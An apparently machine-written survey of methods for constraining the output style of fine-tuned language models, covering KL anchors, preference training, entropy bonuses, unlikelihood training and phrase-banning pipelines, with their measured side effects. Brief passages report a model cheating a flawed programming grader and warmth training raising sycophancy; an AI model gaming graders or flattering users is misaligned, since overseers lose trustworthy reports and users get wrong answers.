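# Constraining the output style of fine-tuned language models: methods, and their effects on capability and calibration

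## What a style constraint is and what it can disturb

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of material, using examples of the answers they want or rewards for producing them. Developers may fine-tune for knowledge or skill, but also for style, such as shorter answers, a warmer tone, no bullet points, replies in only one language, or no use of a phrase that users are tired of. A style constraint is a penalty, reward or limit in the training objective that acts on how the model writes, regardless of content.

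A style constraint should change only a model's style, but fine-tuning often changes other behavior too, because it adjusts the same weights that the model's arithmetic, general knowledge and politeness depend on. Training for brevity can produce a model that omits warnings, and training for warmth can produce one that agrees too readily.

### Style and content

Style is usually defined as how something is expressed, as distinct from what is expressed. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews, defines it as the formal properties of expression that a writer can change without changing the core meaning. It sorts these properties into word choice and sentence structure, larger organisation and tone, and statistical patterns such as boilerplate phrases. For a chatbot, the features that matter most are length, tone, format, vocabulary and language.

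This is a working agreement, not a settled theory. Researchers on style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style, tend to define style by their data. *Text Style Transfer* (2020) describes how they treat whatever label separates one collection of texts from another as style, and sentiment is among the most popular labels. But rewriting a hostile restaurant review as a friendly one changes what it claims about the food. For this reason, *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) argues that the field's assumption that style and content vary independently fails for sentiment.

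One way to define style precisely is to count observable features of the output. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, uses "response style" only for such features and measures eleven of them by fixed rules, including the share of answers with bullets, the number of sentences and the share of formal verb endings. But changing a feature that can be counted can also change the substance of an answer. In one experiment, Han shortened long example answers, always keeping the opening. The share of examples that contained a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, because the main claim comes first in an answer and the qualifications come later.

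### Where the writing is also the work

The separation is weakest for reasoning models, which write out their working before they give a final answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You lose anything you don't write down. Similarly, the tokens so far are the only thing that carries information from one step of a language model to the next. The written reasoning may not describe the computation faithfully, and the model may use a word for something other than its English meaning, but a constraint that removes words can still remove intermediate results.

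A hard cap on answer length is a crude constraint that can lower accuracy. On the arithmetic problems in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% when it wrote about 6,066 tokens per answer, but 53.48% when capped at 1,024. The drop has more to do with this model than with arithmetic, since the plain Phi-4, which does not habitually write out long working, scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens.

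Some of a model's written reasoning is just style. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" while a model reasoned. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems barely changed, and answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

Language and format are intermediate cases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models usually answered more accurately from Swahili or Telugu reasoning when it was translated into English, though the meaning was the same. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer in formats such as JSON, a notation for structured data. All six models with public weights lost accuracy on average, but they recovered most of it when they reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. Three of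 the four closed models lost almost no accuracy when they were only asked for the format, without software that forced valid output. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, but it suggests checking whether any given style constraint affects the finished answer or the text in which the model is still working the answer out.

### Three ways of training a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model so that each example becomes more probable. If p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the loss for one example, the number that training tries to make small, is

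loss = −log p(y|x)

The fine-tuning loss does not distinguish style from content, so a model trained on examples written in short sentences learns to write short sentences, along with anything else the examples have in common.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training, whose probabilities are written q here:

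loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺|x) / q(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / q(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each ratio gives the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, so the loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. β sets the balance between following the preference and staying near the reference model. To train a style this way, a developer pairs two versions of one answer, such as one with a bulleted list and one without. Because the loss depends only on the relative change, it can fall while both answers become less probable. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a common remedy, which is to add an SFT term on the preferred answer.

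Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as running code. A style reward can be as simple as subtracting one point for every bullet. The developer chooses what to reward but does not directly control how the model gets a high score.

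### One objective, two jobs

Most style constraints fit a single template:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

In RL, training maximises a reward, so the same template becomes reward − λ · penalty. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the main objective. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and at a very large λ training does little except reduce the penalty.

The penalty can either impose a style or limit other changes to the model. To impose a style, it might penalize every token beyond the two-hundredth. To limit other changes, it penalizes distance from the reference model, and is then called an anchor penalty. Some training runs use both. Others use only the anchor because the example answers already carry the style. The two aims conflict because the reference model still writes in the old style, so an anchor resists the wanted change along with the unwanted ones.

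The distance in an anchor penalty is most often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. Suppose the reference model opens half its answers with a list and half with a sentence, and the trained model opens 90% with a sentence and 10% with a list. Then, with natural logarithms,

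KL(p‖q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The KL divergence between two identical distributions is zero. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the shift in the example lowers the reward by about 0.037, so training will still favour the shift if it raises the style reward by more than that. The best model under such a penalty is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. Swapping p and q changes the result from 0.368 to 0.511, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. Most RL puts the trained model first, which makes the penalty heavy for text that the reference model would almost never write. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so developers sample answers from the trained model and average log p − log q over them.

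In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answers that always contained the word "goblin", each under the system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message) "You are a helpful assistant". The loss combined a task loss, which taught the habit, with an anchor to limit its spread to other prompts. The anchor was a KL penalty on the difference between the trained model and its frozen starting point when there was no system prompt. Without the anchor, the model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. With it, the figures were 61.0% and 4.5%.

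An anchor's effect depends heavily on the prompt under which it is measured. In a second experiment, the same team used RL on programming problems with a flawed grader that the model could cheat. An ordinary KL penalty, measured under the training prompt, stopped the cheating but also prevented most of the learning, and accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%. An anchor measured under the empty prompt stopped nearly all the cheating, and accuracy reached 44.2%. Results varied by several points from run to run, so the gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in cheating.

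### What to measure

Anyone who wants to judge a style constraint needs at least five kinds of evidence:

- The degree to which the model's answers show the style. This has to come from the answers and not from the training data. Han's shortened examples had a median length of roughly 143 characters, yet models that learned from them still wrote about 1,300.
- Scores on tasks that have nothing to do with style, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A fall in these scores is the capability cost.
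- Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers in which a well-calibrated model has 80% confidence, about 80% are correct; expected calibration error averages the gap.
- Diversity, the variety in what the model writes, for example the share of four-word sequences that are not repeats.
- Behaviour outside the training context, under other instructions and on other subjects. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average rate of a behaviour under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

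A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on another. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on answers in a warmer tone. Four of the models held their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, while the smallest dropped 8.6 points on MMLU. But on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the same training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average.

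When a model performs worse after fine-tuning for a style, the cause may be the style or the fine-tuning itself. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply to the warmth experiment, reports that fine-tuning on similar conversations in their original tone did at least as much damage as fine-tuning on the warm version. Separating the two explanations requires a same-data control, which is a model fine-tuned on the same examples without the style change.

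Diversity scores are especially easy to raise without making the text better. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, trained small models from scratch with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. At the strongest setting, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80, but perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text, rose from 48 to 787. Mahapatra calls this the best setting overall, which is hard to accept because a generator of random words would also score well on diversity. Presentation alone can also make answers look more varied. In *Creative Priming* (2026), one method for training varied answers made them longer and doubled the use of lists, so much of its apparent originality was formatting. The experimenters caught this because they counted length and formatting separately from their main measure.

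### Three kinds of leak

A style constraint leaks when its effects do not stay where the developer wanted them.

The style may spread to unintended contexts. For example, a toy shop's assistant trained to talk like a pirate on the children's page might also do so in a letter about a disputed refund. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward that applied only to a "Nerdy" personality taught models to talk about goblins. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. The investigation started because users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, not because a test score had fallen.

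The style may also bring other traits with it. For example, a tutoring company might train its model to use an encouraging tone and find that it also starts describing pupils' wrong answers as nearly right.

A model may also meet the constraint while the unwanted behaviour continues in another form. For example, a publisher might penalise bulleted lists because readers find the answers choppy. The model stops using bullets but writes strings of one-line paragraphs that open with "First", "Next" and "Finally", so the answers are as choppy as before.

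## Penalties that keep the model close to its starting point

Developers usually limit the side effects of style training by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one idealised case, where the reward depends only on style and training finds the best possible model, a short calculation gives the penalty's exact effect. It predicts how much accuracy the model should lose by adopting a style, and any further loss in a real training run must have another cause.

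### The best possible model

Take a single prompt. The reference model gives answer y with probability q(y), the trained model gives it with probability p(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y). RL with an anchor maximises

average reward − β · KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( p(y) / q(y) ) ]

Now define a third distribution, p*:

p*(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β · log( p*(y)/q(y) ) + β · log Z, and substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

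β · log Z − β · KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The second is zero when p equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the best possible model. Lambert works through the same result in more detail.

At the optimum, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised, where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty weight. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a penalty weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. If one answer earns a point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

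The formula can only reweight answers that the reference model already gives. If one answer in a million uses pirate talk, making every answer do so requires a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000,000. The model would also rarely produce such an answer during RL for the reward to reinforce, which is a good reason to teach an unfamiliar style from examples first.

### What a style should cost

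Suppose a terse answer scores one point and a long answer scores zero, regardless of content. Training then raises the probability of every terse answer by the same factor, so the terse answers keep their proportions relative to one another, as do the long ones. The trained model is terse more often, but its terse answers have the same mix of right and wrong as before. The predicted loss of capability depends only on how much more often the model is terse and how much the reference model's accuracy differs between the two styles.

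For example, say the reference model answers tersely 20% of the time with 60% accuracy, and at length 80% of the time with 80% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 · 60% + 0.8 · 80% = 76%. A reward that multiplies the odds of a terse answer by 16 takes them from 1:4 to 4:1, so 80% of answers are now terse. Accuracy falls to 0.8 · 60% + 0.2 · 80% = 64%, and the KL divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83 nats

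Other penalty weights give other points on the same line:

| β | Odds of a terse answer multiplied by | Terse answers | Accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 20% | 76% | 0 |
| 0.72 | 4 | 50% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 0.36 | 16 | 80% | 64% | 0.83 |
| 0.24 | 64 | 94% | 61% | 1.30 |
| close to 0 | very large | 100% | 60% | 1.61 |

Accuracy can't fall below 60%, however weak the penalty. But a stronger penalty preserves accuracy only by leaving more answers long, and no value of β gives a model that is terse 80% of the time and right 70% of the time. To get such a model, the developer has to make the terse answers more accurate, for instance by also rewarding correctness.

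The accuracy gap between terse and long answers has to be measured on the same prompts, because a model may be terse mainly when a question is easy. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model answers them tersely 36% of the time, with 95% accuracy in either style. On the hard half it is terse only 4% of the time, and is right in 20% of its terse answers and 60% of its long ones. Across all questions, terse answers are right 87.5% of the time and long ones 74%, so terseness appears to improve accuracy. But multiplying the odds of a terse answer by 16 makes 40% of the answers to hard questions terse, and overall accuracy falls from 76.7% to 69.5%. A developer can avoid this mistake by sampling the reference model many times on each prompt and sorting the answers by style. This also lets the developer estimate the loss in accuracy before any training.

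### Why real training does worse

The calculation assumes that training can make terse answers more likely without changing anything else. But the same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an update that shortens one answer also changes others, including answers to prompts that were not in the training data. A penalty limits these changes only on the prompts where the developer measures it, and even there the measurement is an estimate from a finite sample of answers.

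In SFT, a person or another model usually writes the examples, and the model being trained learns that writer's facts and mistakes along with the style. This also changes the content within each style, which the calculation does not allow for.

The resulting losses are often modest. Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Its average on three mathematics tests rose from 60.5 to 65.7, while its average on two tests of truthfulness and toxicity fell from 69.9 to 67.6. To reduce this loss, they deliberately made a slightly worse copy of the model at each step and penalised the difference between the two models' internal activations. With this penalty, the averages were 66.7 and 69.0. They were training a skill rather than a style, but the fall in the truthfulness and toxicity average is the kind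 of loss that the ideal calculation leaves out.

### The two directions of KL divergence

The usual anchor in RL, KL(p‖q), and its reverse, KL(q‖p), penalise different changes.

If the model in the example stops giving long answers altogether, KL(p‖q) is 1.61 nats, but KL(q‖p) is infinite because the trained model gives zero probability to answers that the reference model wrote 80% of the time. Suppose instead that 10% of the trained model's answers take some strange form that the reference model uses once in a million. KL(p‖q) is then about 1.06 nats and KL(q‖p) only 0.11. The usual direction, KL(p‖q), therefore penalizes new oddities more heavily than the reverse does, but its penalty for dropping old habits is limited. That suits a developer who wants to get rid of bullet points better than one who wants to keep the model's variety.

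SFT also minimises a KL divergence, though its formula doesn't look like one. If d is the distribution from which the example answers come, then

KL(d‖p) = Σ d(y) · log d(y) − Σ d(y) · log p(y)

The first sum doesn't depend on the model, and the second part is the average SFT loss. Because the distribution of examples comes first in the KL divergence, the loss is very large wherever the examples contain something the model gives low probability, so the model has to spread its probability over everything in them. RL with an anchor minimises KL(p‖p*), so the model can concentrate its probability on some high-reward answers and give little to the others.

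### Choosing the penalty weight

The simplest choice is a fixed β, found by training with several values and comparing the results. An adaptive scheme sets a target for the KL divergence instead and adjusts β during training. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the rule from the first work to apply RL from human feedback to language models:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

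β grows when the model has drifted too far, which pulls the model back, and shrinks when the model is closer to its starting point than it needs to be. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

A constrained formulation makes the limit explicit. Training maximises the average reward subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ δ. The standard method for such problems adds a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the violation of the limit:

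average reward − β · ( KL(p‖q) − δ )

For any fixed β this has the same optimum as before, since β · δ is a constant. But training now also adjusts β, raising it while the model is over the limit and lowering it, though never below zero, while the model is under. At the solution, either the model is exactly at the limit or β is zero and the limit has no effect. The final β is also the reward gained per extra nat allowed, for small changes in the limit. In the terse example, a limit of 0.83 nats gives β = 0.36, so allowing another 0.01 nats would raise the share of terse answers by about 0.36 percentage points.

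For style, it is often more natural to set a minimum share of answers in the desired style, say 80% terse answers, and minimise the KL divergence subject to that. A developer may well know what share they want, but hardly anyone knows in advance that the KL limit should be, say, 0.83 nats.

In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose choosing β to maximize reward per nat of KL divergence. They search for this value by bisection, training a model at each step with a β halfway between a lower and an upper bound. If the model's average reward exceeds β times its KL divergence, β is too small and becomes the new lower bound; otherwise, it becomes the new upper bound.

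They tried this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to continue the words "Once upon a time" and earned a reward for every character. GPT-5-mini graded the stories for coherence. The longest stories were less coherent, but the search found settings near the bend of the curve, where the stories were much longer and still mostly coherent. A grid of β values with the same number of training runs tended to give models nearer one extreme or the other. This is preliminary evidence from one prompt and a very simple reward.

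The method also leaves the developer to decide how much style is enough, by choosing a margin. It counts reward only above a threshold, which is the reference model's average plus the margin, because without a margin the best ratio would come from hardly changing the model at all. In the terse example, a margin of 0.1 leads to β = 0.96 and 41% terse answers, while a margin of 0.3 leads to β = 0.36 and 80%.

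Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents don't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among them. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set β to zero. Lambert's explanation for omitting the penalty is that a model can over-optimise a learned reward more easily than an automatic check such as a unit test. This is a weak argument for dropping the penalty from style training, because a program can count bullets reliably, but a low count doesn't mean that the text reads well.

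Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, sought a middle ground between a fixed KL penalty and no constraint. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with RL on dialogue and programming problems. With an ordinary KL penalty the reward levelled off early, and without any penalty it rose and then collapsed. In their method, the reference model corrects each answer as little as possible, and the trained model learns from the correction if it earns a higher reward than the original. Sound answers are left unchanged, so they create almost no pull towards the starting point. With this method, the reward kept rising while the KL divergence grew steadily. It could suit style training because the new style might survive the corrections, but the reference model would need instructions not to undo it.

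### What an anchor protects in practice

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives on the same subjects, including school mathematics and legal reasoning, with up to 800,000 tokens of training. Their measures included persona drift, a change in the personality a model shows. They asked the models standard questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and recorded how often the answers matched those traits.

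With small or moderate amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. From 400,000 tokens on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with these traits noticeably more often after SFT on mathematics, although nothing in the data was about personality. DPO also caused drift, as did inoculation prompting, in which half the training prompts explicitly ask for some bad behaviour so that the model associates that behaviour with the request. Two objectives, SFT with a KL penalty and ORPO, showed no statistically significant drift at any size. ORPO has no reference model and adds a preference term to the SFT loss. ORPO and DPO both learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the pairs alone can't explain why only DPO caused drift. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO keeps the model close to its starting point.

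The KL penalty had a surprisingly clear effect for a weight of only 0.001. The published formula subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimises, which would reward drift, but this is presumably a misprint. The penalty did not make the models safer in every respect. After training on mathematics, attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with plain SFT, averaged over all amounts of training. On the other three subjects, the success rates were about equal.

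Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty weight more directly in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*. They taught Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates both text and images, an anime style from 1,141 captioned pictures and, in separate runs, a poetic style from old verse. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, and varied only the weight of a KL penalty. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as one of their checks on abilities they had not trained.

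| Penalty weight | Distance from anime style | MMLU after anime training | Perplexity on poetry | MMLU after poetry training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 49.2% | 32.7 | 48.1% |
| 0 | 0.155 | 49.5% | 24.5 | 47.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.100 | 49.3% | 24.5 | 48.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 49.7% | 24.9 | 47.9% |
| 1 | 0.205 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 47.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.221 | 49.2% | 26.7 | 48.3% |

Lower is better for distance and perplexity, and the two MMLU columns use different numbers of questions. A moderate penalty helped the model learn the style for images, but a strong one nearly prevented it from learning. Poetry only got worse as the penalty's weight rose. MMLU scores stayed within the margin of error even with no penalty, so the penalty had little damage to prevent in these runs. There was only one run per setting, so small losses remain possible. Four other objectives, including a penalty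 on logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), preserved untrained abilities just as well, but none brought the images as close to the style.

Colasurdo and colleagues trained the same model several times in a row. Training on anime did not harm the original model's English. But after a first round of training on Welsh text, the same anime training raised English perplexity from 12.2 to 229.8, and the model produced only blank space when asked to continue a sentence. The KL penalty had applied throughout, but only to the image output. Adding a KL penalty on the text output kept English perplexity at 13.5, and the model learned the anime style equally well.

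Even then the model lost most of its Welsh, because the second penalty pulled it towards the original model, which had little ability in the language. This kind of penalty can only preserve what the reference model can do, so a developer who adds a style to an already fine-tuned model should measure distance from that model and not from an earlier release. Some developers also compute the KL penalty on a small separate set of prompts that represent what they want to protect.

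### Rewarding variety

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy regularisation rewards this spread, usually to make the text more varied:

loss = prediction loss − λ · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

Rewarding a model for higher entropy is equivalent to an anchor penalty whose reference model u picks tokens uniformly at random. If there are V possible tokens and the model's distribution over them is p, then KL(p‖u) = log V − H(p), so raising the entropy H(p) moves the model closer to u.

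A small λ does little harm. Suppose one word comes next in 90% of cases in the training text and another in the remaining 10%. The model with the lowest loss gives the more common word a probability of 88% at λ = 0.1, 71% at λ = 1 and 57% at λ = 5, where the two words are almost equally likely.

Mahapatra's small models were four copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in λ. They were trained from scratch, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as semicolons, bullet points and the word "robust", and divided each feature's frequency in the model's output by its frequency in human text, so a ratio of 1 means the two frequencies match.

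| λ | Average ratio to human text | Share of distinct four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 54 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 787 |

The ratios of 0.96 and 0.78, which Mahapatra describes as stylistic accuracy, are averages, and an average close to 1 can hide large errors in both directions. At λ = 5 the model used "robust" 4.6 times as often as people do and numbered lists 3.2 times as often. It used em dashes an eighth as often, and several of the features never appeared. The average also rises and falls as λ grows, which would be strange if it truly measured style. The better trade-off is λ = 0.1, which made the text noticeably more varied and raised perplexity by only 11%.

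### Does distance predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims, roughly, that KL divergence from the starting point predicts how much a model forgets. The researchers compared models after RL and after SFT on a new task, and found that RL forgot less at the same level of skill. When they plotted forgetting against KL divergence, both kinds of model fell on one curve, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). They measured the divergence only on the new task, so it predicted losses on tasks that weren't used to measure it. If this holds, developers could estimate how much capability a model loses when it is trained on a style, without running benchmarks.

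They then tested whether forgetting depended on the distance from the original model or only on the training method. On a small synthetic task, they could work out which correct answers were closest to the original model, and SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text.

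In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that RL causes less forgetting, but they found a much weaker link between forgetting and distance from the starting model. Across their models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. They point out that most of the evidence in *RL's Razor* comes from synthetic tasks. They estimated each of their own divergences from 100 examples, and noise in those estimates would weaken the correlation somewhat. On present evidence, a large KL divergence is a reason to test a model more carefully, but a model with a small divergence still needs testing.

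There are two other reasons for caution. First, both papers measure KL(q‖p), with the original model first, while the usual anchor penalises KL(p‖q), so a run can have a low penalty and still score badly on the predictor. Second, in the chained runs of Colasurdo and colleagues, the same training on the same images was harmless from one starting point and ruinous from another.

The finding still suggests a simple way to prepare data for style training. Of all models that are always terse, the one closest to the reference model in KL(p‖q) gives the reference model's own terse answers, in their original proportions. A developer can sample the reference model many times, discard the long answers, and use the rest for SFT. For a style the model rarely produces, the nearest substitute is to have it rewrite the training examples in its own words. Nam and colleagues included a method of this kind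 in their comparison on mathematics, with mixed results. With Mistral-7B, it preserved general knowledge and reasoning slightly better than ordinary SFT, but with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its reasoning score was slightly lower.

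## Penalties on particular words, phrases and punctuation

The most direct way to constrain style is to make a particular word less probable. A program can easily check the result by counting how often the word still appears. But a model's probabilities always add up to one, so making one word less probable makes others more probable. The methods below differ mainly in how well they control which words become more probable.

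### Unlikelihood training

Researchers first built such penalties to stop models from repeating themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Their remedy adds a term to the usual loss:

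loss = −log p(x) − α · Σ log( 1 − p(c) )

Here x is the correct next word, the sum runs over a set of unwanted words c, and α is the penalty weight. The added term is near zero when the unwanted words are improbable and grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches 1. In the simplest version, the unwanted words are all the earlier words of the passage except x.

This cut duplicates to 28% and raised perplexity from 25.6 to 26.9. A further 1,500 updates, half of which penalised repeats in the model's own continuations, reduced duplicates to 6%, with perplexity at 26.7. Crowdworkers found the resulting text more natural than the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

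The penalty also changes the logits of words that are neither correct nor unwanted. Ordinary training lowers these logits slightly at each step. If there is one unwanted word, with probability u, the penalty multiplies that change by 1 − α · u/(1 − u). At α = 1, the factor is negative when u is above 0.5, so training raises the logits instead. At u = 0.8 the factor is −3, and they rise three times as much as they would otherwise have fallen. The side effect is therefore worst when the model strongly prefers the unwanted word, as it does with a verbal tic. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this as one reason why the simple version works poorly, since the irrelevant words it boosts can themselves be repeated.

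Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method to words that a chatbot overuses. They scaled each word's penalty by

m · log( m / h )

where m is the word's frequency in the model's text and h its frequency in human text. The penalty applies only while m is larger than h, so it vanishes once the model uses the word as often as people do. They grouped words by how common they are in human conversation and measured each group's share of the model's output:

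| | Most common words | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Before the penalty | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
| α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

With the strongest penalty, the model used the most common words as often as humans do. But much of the probability taken from those words went to words of medium frequency, which the model had slightly underused and now overused, while the rarest words hardly gained. Li and colleagues call the drawback small, which understates a 26% increase in perplexity at this setting.

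### How Antislop finds overused phrases

Many readers now recognise AI prose by its stock phrases, which they call slop. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a pipeline that finds a model's favourite phrases and trains them out. It starts from a ratio:

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

The model writes 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. The pipeline counts single words and sequences of two or three words, and compares the counts with those from human text. It drops very common words such as "the" from the sequences. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. It used "heart hammered ribs", which is shortened from phrases like "her heart hammered against her ribs", 1,192 times as often.

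These ratios can be misleading. An invented name is so rare in human text that even moderate use produces an enormous ratio. Single words are compared with a general frequency list rather than with fiction, so ordinary story words such as "muttered" and "nodded" rank as overused in most of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled. Some of this apparent overuse comes from the genre. Paech and colleagues recommend that a person review the list before it is used, and they make a separate list for each model because overused patterns differ between model families. In the published configuration, a list of 2,000 patterns contains 1,000 words, 500 pairs and 500 triples.

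### Turning a banned phrase into training data

Banning a phrase by forbidding its first token also forbids every other word that begins with that token. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning it this way also bans "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned this way, Gemma's writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

The Antislop sampler lets the model write the whole phrase first. It then goes back to the position where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first token, and draws again. A strength setting s between 0 and 1 controls the reduction:

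new probability = old probability · 10^(−10s)

Before the new draw, the sampler discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest token probability. This allows a banned word when nothing else fits. For example, in an essay on tapestry weaving, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005 after "The art of". At s = 0.2, the penalty lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, but "mural" has only a twentieth of that. With a cut-off of one tenth, "tapestry" remains the only candidate and stays in the text.

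The sampler removed every banned pattern from Gemma's stories without lowering their quality scores. But repeated rewriting cut throughput by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Training the model to avoid the patterns prevents this slowdown, and the sampler supplies the training data. Each time it backtracks, it records the preceding text, the token that began the banned phrase, and the plausible alternatives to that token. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Because the alternatives come from the model's own distribution, training on them does not introduce another writer's facts or habits.

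### The three parts of the loss

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains on that single position. Its loss has one term that imposes the constraint and two that act as anchor penalties:

loss = preference term + 0.05 · target term + 0.4 · non-target term

The preference term compares each alternative's logit with the banned token's. If the gap between them is g and the required margin is m, the alternative contributes

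log( 1 + exp(m − g) )

The term is a weighted average of these contributions. The weight is 1 when an alternative is less probable than the banned token, shrinks as the alternative becomes more probable than the banned token, and reaches zero at the margin. At the default margin of 2, an alternative is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the banned token. When four alternatives have all reached the margin, the banned token's probability is at most 3.3%, and the example stops contributing to this term.

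The target term covers the logits of the banned token and its alternatives. Each can differ from the reference model's logit by up to 0.5 without penalty, and the term is the average squared excess beyond that. The non-target term is the average squared change in all the other logits, so it penalizes even small changes.

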